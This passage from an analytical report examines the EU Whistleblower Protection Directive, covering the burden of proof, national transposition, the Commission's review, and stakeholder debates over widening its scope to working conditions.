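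The wording matters because people can take "good faith" to refer to motive. In a 2010 resolution quoted in the Halet judgment, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accepted good faith only if the whistleblower had no "unlawful or unethical objectives". The European Court of Human Rights also includes good faith in its criteria, and noted that Halet had not acted for profit or to harm PwC. The court is therefore stricter than the directive about motives, though it has been more lenient about stolen documents.

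By 2021 Eurocadres was less satisfied with the phrase it had defended. Mackiewicz called it "problematic" because the directive does not define it. The proposed solution was to test whether a disinterested observer could agree with the whistleblower. Mackiewicz described this test as a common global definition, but the only court decision cited for it is American.

A payroll clerk might notice two identical payments to a supplier on the same day and report a fraud, when in fact the supplier had delivered twice. The clerk's belief would meet Eurocadres' definition, because another clerk could easily have drawn the same conclusion. The clerk would probably be protected without that definition too. Recital 32 covers honest mistakes, based on the information available to the person at the time, and recital 43 covers reasonable suspicions without proof, though not unsubstantiated rumours. Eurocadres'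 definition would make the law easier to understand but would seldom change the result.

Article 6(1) contains no "public interest test", although Mackiewicz describes it as having one. If a national legislator took that description literally and required every whistleblower to prove that a report served the public interest, the law would fall below the directive's minimum standard.

Whistleblowers do not always have to prove that their belief was reasonable. If an employer sues them for defamation or disclosing trade secrets, the employer must prove under recital 97 that they did not meet the directive's conditions.

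### Who has to prove what

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report. Under Article 21(5), whistleblowers therefore need only establish that they made a report and suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that the measure "was based on duly justified grounds". Under the stricter wording of Recital 93, the employer should have to demonstrate that the measure "was not linked in any way" to the report.

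Eurocadres counted the reversed burden of proof as a gain in 2019. But in 2021 Mackiewicz argued that the wording of Article 21(5) had weakened it by letting employers justify retaliation with any reason they could find, and called for national laws to close this loophole. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* identifies the same problem and proposes a more precise rule, under which employers would need clear and convincing evidence that they had independent reasons for the measure and that the report had not influenced it at all.

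Much depends on the wording. For example, a worker in a purchasing department reports that a manager is using an EU grant to pay fake suppliers. Six weeks later, the company dismisses the worker for submitting expense claims late.

Without the presumption, the worker would generally have to prove that the company acted because of the report. The timing is suspicious but proves little, and any emails that reveal the real reason are on the company's servers. With the presumption, the worker can start with the acknowledgement of the report and the dismissal letter. Under either wording, the worker wins if the company's evidence then leaves the court undecided. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what the evidence shows.

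| What the evidence shows | Under recital 93 | Under Article 21(5), read on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The claims were not late | The worker wins | The worker wins |
| The claims were late, but colleagues who did the same received only a reminder | The worker wins, unless the company can explain the difference | The worker probably wins, because dismissal looks hard to justify |
| The company always dismisses people for this, but checked the worker's claims only because of the report | The worker wins | The company may win |
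| A routine audit, planned before the report, found the late claims, and the company dismissed everyone responsible | The company wins | The company wins |

The wordings clearly lead to different results only when the employer has a genuine reason and the report also played a part. Mackiewicz therefore overstated the problem, because a court can reject a reason that is false or too trivial. But the remaining gap is serious, since most employees have made mistakes and an employer that wants to get rid of a whistleblower can search years of records for one.

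A recital cannot override an article, so the company in the example would rely on Article 21(5). The worker's best answer is that the two texts are compatible. Article 5(11) defines retaliation as something "prompted by" a report, so an employer rebutting the presumption should have to show that the report did not prompt the dismissal. On this reading, a reason the company sought because of the report is not "duly justified". The company could reply with recital 44, which requires a "close link" between the report and the harm and lets employers take decisions that a report did not prompt.

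National legislators could settle the argument by adopting the wording of recital 93. According to a 2026 Transparency International report summarised by Nowers, many have instead repeated the directive's language without making sure the burden of proof actually shifts.

In *Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act*, Nordmann describes the first Dutch Supreme Court ruling on the presumption, which shows another way for an employer to rebut it. An employee had reported conflicts of interest and breaches of procurement rules in 2022, and a lower court later ended the employment contract because the working relationship had broken down. The Supreme Court confirmed that the employer had to disprove a connection with the report, but accepted that the employer had done so by proving an irreparable loss of trust. Courts should treat this reason with caution, because accusing colleagues of wrongdoing is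 itself likely to damage trust. Under the wording of recital 93, an employer would have to show that trust had broken down for a reason other than the report.

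## National laws and the Commission's review, 2021–2026

Most member states missed the 17 December 2021 deadline for transposing the directive. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had notified complete laws by then, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), its first report on the national laws. Nowers counts four countries, and the fourth may be Denmark, which adopted its law in June 2021 but which the Commission lists under 2022.

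In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement proceedings (the procedure for making governments comply with EU law) against the other 24 states. In March 2023 it took six of them to the Court of Justice of the EU: Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland. All six received financial penalties, and Estonia and Poland completed their laws only in 2024, according to the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society groups in EU lawmaking. The Commission's own report was also late. It was due in December 2023 and came out on 3 July 2024.

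### What the Commission found in 2024

The Commission concluded that every state had transposed the directive's main provisions, but many had made mistakes. It mostly gave rough quantities ("several", "about half") without naming countries. Many of the mistakes concerned points that Eurocadres had raised.

Most strikingly, several states oblige people to report internally first, or let them go straight to an authority only in certain circumstances. Eurocadres and its allies had defeated that rule in Brussels in March 2019, but some national legislators brought it back. A few laws also appeared to make protection depend on the whistleblower's motives.

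The European Commission found that a large majority of states had gone beyond the scope the directive requires. Several covered all breaches of national law, or all serious ones, that may harm the public interest, and a few added labour law or occupational health and safety. Others fell short of the minimum. Several left out acts that respect the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, which mainly affects reports about corporate tax. Whistleblowers in a future case like LuxLeaks could therefore be left unprotected. Several had also not included laws that the EU later added to the Annex, such as its rules on crypto-assets.

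Some states did not properly protect facilitators. Several had dropped the requirement that a facilitator's help be confidential. The Commission warned that this change, though it might seem to make things easier for unions, could lead to facilitators being mistaken for recipients of a public disclosure, which has weaker protection.

Roughly half the member states had weakened the immunity for obtaining documents, usually by leaving out the word "self-standing". Without that word, a whistleblower could lose the immunity by committing almost any offence while copying files. The Commission explained that an offence is self-standing if it is unrelated to the report or unnecessary for revealing the breach. This interpretation seems more generous to whistleblowers than recital 92 on hacking and trespass, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

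The Commission also favoured workers on the burden of proof, interpreting Article 21(5) in line with the stricter wording of recital 93. Several states had departed from this, for example by requiring whistleblowers to show first that a measure looked like retaliation. In one state, the reversed burden applied for only two years.

By April 2026 all 27 member states had laws, but none fully complied with the directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Governments had paid penalties for passing their laws late, but the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the laws' failure to comply fully.

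EU pressure has nevertheless changed some laws. Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have amended theirs, and Nowers attributes several of the changes to Commission feedback or conditions on EU recovery money. Whistleblowing Monitor reported that Slovakia's government moved to abolish the national whistleblowing authority, then reversed course after EU enforcement and a court suspension. The directive gives such bodies limited security. Nowers and Terracol point out in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026) that it does not require a single national authority for oversight and enforcement.

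### Four national laws compared

Denmark and France deliberately went further than the directive. The EESC called Romania's approach "minimal and compliance-driven". Latvia's law gives unions an unusual role.

| | Denmark | France | Latvia | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people can report** | The directive's areas, serious breaches of Danish law and "other serious matters" | Crimes, breaches of EU or French law, and threats to the public interest even if nobody broke a law | Violations that affect the public interest, including threats to labour safety | The directive's areas and some breaches of national law |
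| **Anonymous reports** | The national external scheme accepts them | Allowed | Not accepted: a report must include the person's name and address | Authorities must examine them if they contain enough information |
| **Trade unions** | Advise workers but have no role in running channels | Have protection as facilitators, including as organisations | Can pass on a worker's report | Can assist whistleblowers but have no formal mandate |

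Danish officials told the EESC that they had chosen a wide scope so that people would not have to separate EU law from national law, which was also Eurocadres' argument. But the Danish law generally excludes minor violations and complaints that concern only the whistleblower's own employment conditions, so people still have to judge how serious a problem is. The officials admitted that they find this difficult themselves and often have to consult specialist authorities.

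In France, the nurse who wants to report missed rest breaks could report them as a breach of French law. In Denmark, the nurse would probably need to show a serious or repeated breach that also affected others. In Latvia, much would depend on whether the authorities saw a public interest in the case, and union representatives there said that cases with both a labour side and a public side are not always treated as whistleblowing. In Romania, the outcome is hard to predict. When the EESC asked four Romanian organisations whether their law went beyond the directive's scope, two said yes and two said no.

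French law comes closest to what Eurocadres wanted for unions, because it protects organisations as well as individuals who help a whistleblower. A French union still cannot be a whistleblower. Some people the EESC interviewed wanted to change that, while others feared confusion or abuse. Latvia lets workers send a report through a union, though the report must still carry someone's name.

None of this guarantees unions a say in how employers design their channels. The EESC asked 40 organisations in five countries whether employers had introduced internal channels after consulting the social partners and with their agreement. Ten said yes, seven said no and 23 did not know. So many "don't knows" make a firm conclusion difficult, but they hardly suggest that joint design is common. French unions said that some employers only notify staff representatives, and that collective agreements on whistleblowing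 remain rare.

French law also addresses the objection about documents most directly. Its immunity covers taking and passing on documents that are strictly necessary for a report, whereas Romanian law is less explicit. According to the EESC's summaries, the Danish, French and Latvian laws all put the burden of proof on the employer, which must show that its action had no connection with the report. If the laws are worded as clearly as the summaries, they close the loophole that Mackiewicz described. But the summaries are paraphrases, and the dispute over Article 21(5) depends on a few exact words.

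The more generous laws may still be stricter than the directive about who qualifies for protection. The EESC describes the Danish, French and Romanian laws as protecting people who report in "good faith", the phrase that Eurocadres tried to keep out of the directive in 2018. The French definition also excludes anyone who receives direct payment for reporting. If courts read good faith as a test of motive, these laws fall below the EU minimum.

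Romania's 2022 law restricted the examination of anonymous reports, but parliament relaxed the rules in 2023 after pressure from EU institutions and civil society. Romanian campaigners also complained that the 2022 law had weakened the protection public employees had had since 2004 when making public disclosures. Article 25 of the directive forbids governments from using transposition as a reason to lower existing protection in the areas the directive covers, a safeguard Eurocadres had demanded.

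### What the review has to consider

Article 27(3) of the EU directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the directive had worked. The Commission must also consider extending the directive to "further Union acts or areas", in particular "to protect workers' health and safety and working conditions". The Council of the EU recorded this clause in March 2019 as part of the compromise that kept worker protection out of the directive.

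When Parliament approved the law, the Commission made a separate statement, reproduced in Better Regulation (2019). It said that at the review it "will consider the possibility of proposing to extend" the law's scope to certain acts based on Articles 153 and 157 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, after consulting the social partners where appropriate.

Neither text promises a proposal, and the statement is narrower than Eurocadres' demands. Article 153 covers working conditions and health and safety, and Article 157 covers equal pay and equal treatment of women and men at work. EU laws against discrimination on grounds such as race, age or disability rest on a different treaty article, so an extension limited to Articles 153 and 157 would protect a worker who reports unequal pay between women and men, but not necessarily one who reports that the company rejects disabled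 applicants. It would also not cover reports of breaches of purely national law. The promise to consult unions and employers does address ETUC's complaint that the Commission had failed to do so in 2018, and could give Eurocadres a formal say.

The Commission opened the evaluation with a call for evidence in August 2025. Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway* gives the opening date as 25 August and the EESC gives it as 21 August, but both say the call closed on 18 September. The Commission wanted to know whether the directive had encouraged reporting, whether its benefits justified its costs, and whether it had achieved more than national laws could have alone. It received 74 replies. According to Nowers and Terracol, more than half came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences, mostly in Ireland. A longer public consultation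 ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026.

Searches turned up no Eurocadres submission to either round. Its recorded demands are therefore the earlier ones, from 2018–2021.

The Commission said in 2024 that it would deliver the report "no later than 2026", and it missed the December 2025 deadline. Whistleblowing Monitor gave the last quarter of 2026 as the completion date. No final report was publicly known by early December 2026. In *The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026), published on 24 November, the NGO Just Access was still asking whether the directive needed revision.

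### The EESC's divided answers

The Commission invited the EESC to contribute the views of unions, employers and civil society. A study group of 12 members, four from each of these groups, consulted 84 organisations in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. Of these, 67 took part in country visits in February and March 2026. The rapporteur, Giulia Barbucci, came from the Italian union confederation CGIL.

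The EESC also received 40 completed questionnaires. Public authorities sent 13, civil society organisations ten, workers' organisations seven and employers' organisations four. The other six came from a mixed group that included private companies and media associations. Twelve replies came from Denmark and only four from Romania.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit on material scope make the directive less effective? | 16 | 12 | 12 |
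| Should protection cover social issues, such as harassment, discrimination or health and safety, that harm the public interest? | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| Has leaving out work-related harm to the public interest created gaps or inconsistencies in national protection? | 6 | 11 | 23 |

When asked directly about the directive's scope, 18 organisations wanted to keep it as it was and 14 wanted to expand it. Some respondents evidently saw a problem but did not want the EU to solve it. In Latvia, four of the seven respondents said the limit made the directive less effective, yet five wanted to keep the limit.

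Respondents in countries with broad national laws were not always less worried about the EU minimum. None of the 12 Danish respondents thought that the limit reduced the directive's effectiveness. But in France, which has the broadest of these laws, six of the nine respondents said that the limit did harm, and six wanted social issues covered.

The 17–16 split shows that Eurocadres' main demand divides the people who work with these laws. With 40 replies from five countries, it cannot show what Europeans, or even unions and employers in general, think about the scope, and one organisation changing its mind could have produced a tie. The key points of the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* say that "many stakeholders" find the scope too narrow but do not mention that a similar number disagreed.

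The EESC adopted its evaluation at its June 2026 plenary session. In 2018 it had urged the Commission to add workers' rights to the directive's legal basis, but its 2026 key points report the criticism of the scope without recommending an amendment. The EESC does favour closer involvement of unions, and independent national advisory bodies that would include unions, employers and civil society. It says fear of retaliation remains one of the main reasons people do not come forward.

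### Amending the directive or enforcing it

The strongest institutional support for changing the text comes from the national authorities that deal with whistleblowers. In April 2026, their network, NEIWA (2026), asked the Commission for targeted amendments, backed by guidance. It wanted a broader minimum scope that would include serious breaches of national law but exclude personal grievances. It specifically mentioned that the directive does not protect people who report breaches of rules on health and safety and working conditions. It also wanted to require all member states to accept anonymous reports.

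These proposals overlap with Eurocadres' demands, and they carry weight because they come from officials who apply the law. NEIWA pointed to another gap that affects professionals. In some countries, a person who reports directly to the police or a prosecutor, without using a designated channel, has no protection. It also noted that it is unclear whether whistleblowers can be prosecuted for acts such as making an unauthorised recording to obtain evidence. However, it asked for the rule on the burden of proof to be applied consistently, not reworded, and its main recommendations do not include stronger rights for unions.

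The Whistleblowing International Network, by contrast, opposed revising the directive. Writing for the network, Nowers and Terracol accepted many of the same criticisms of the text, including the limited scope, the ambiguous burden of proof and the lack of protection for organisations that support whistleblowers. But they considered these problems secondary to poor national laws and weak enforcement. They feared that reopening the directive while the EU was trying to reduce burdens on business would give its opponents a chance to weaken it. Companies might, for instance, seek to raise the threshold for compulsory internal channels from 50 to 250 employees.

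That change would affect the people Eurocadres represents. A manager at a company with 100 employees could still report to an authority, but might no longer have an official internal channel. Without one, a manager who reported to the managing director would have to rely on the directive's unclear rules about informal reports.

Recent research supports the network's emphasis on practice. Nowers reports an average score of 14.2 out of 20 in the comparison of all 27 laws. The laws scored 94.4% on the range of people they protect but only 50% on full compensation. In a separate project, VoiceGuard interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals who support them, such as lawyers and psychologists, in six countries. It found that retaliation comes quickly, while legal remedies take so long that even people who win in court may have lost their careers. These interviews are too few to show how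 common such cases are, but they explain why wider legal coverage may not persuade people to report.

Business groups also had complaints. Danish respondents told the EESC that the rules imposed heavy administrative burdens, especially on small companies. Latvian business organisations wanted simpler rules and less reliance on long annexes that quickly go out of date. Unions also dislike the Annex, but they want to replace it with broader protection, whereas the Latvian businesses mainly wanted clearer obligations. The EESC suggested that small companies could share reporting systems or use one for their whole sector, which would reduce costs without removing the duty to provide a channel.

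The case against reopening the directive is strongest where the existing text already gives whistleblowers what they need. The Commission can act against countries that require internal reporting first or have weakened the immunity for documents, and it has had the evidence since 2024. The directive does not require countries to protect reports about rest breaks, accept anonymous reports or let a union representative into a meeting, so the Commission cannot use infringement proceedings to make them do so. To get these changes, campaigners have to persuade the EU to amend the directive or each national parliament to go beyond it.
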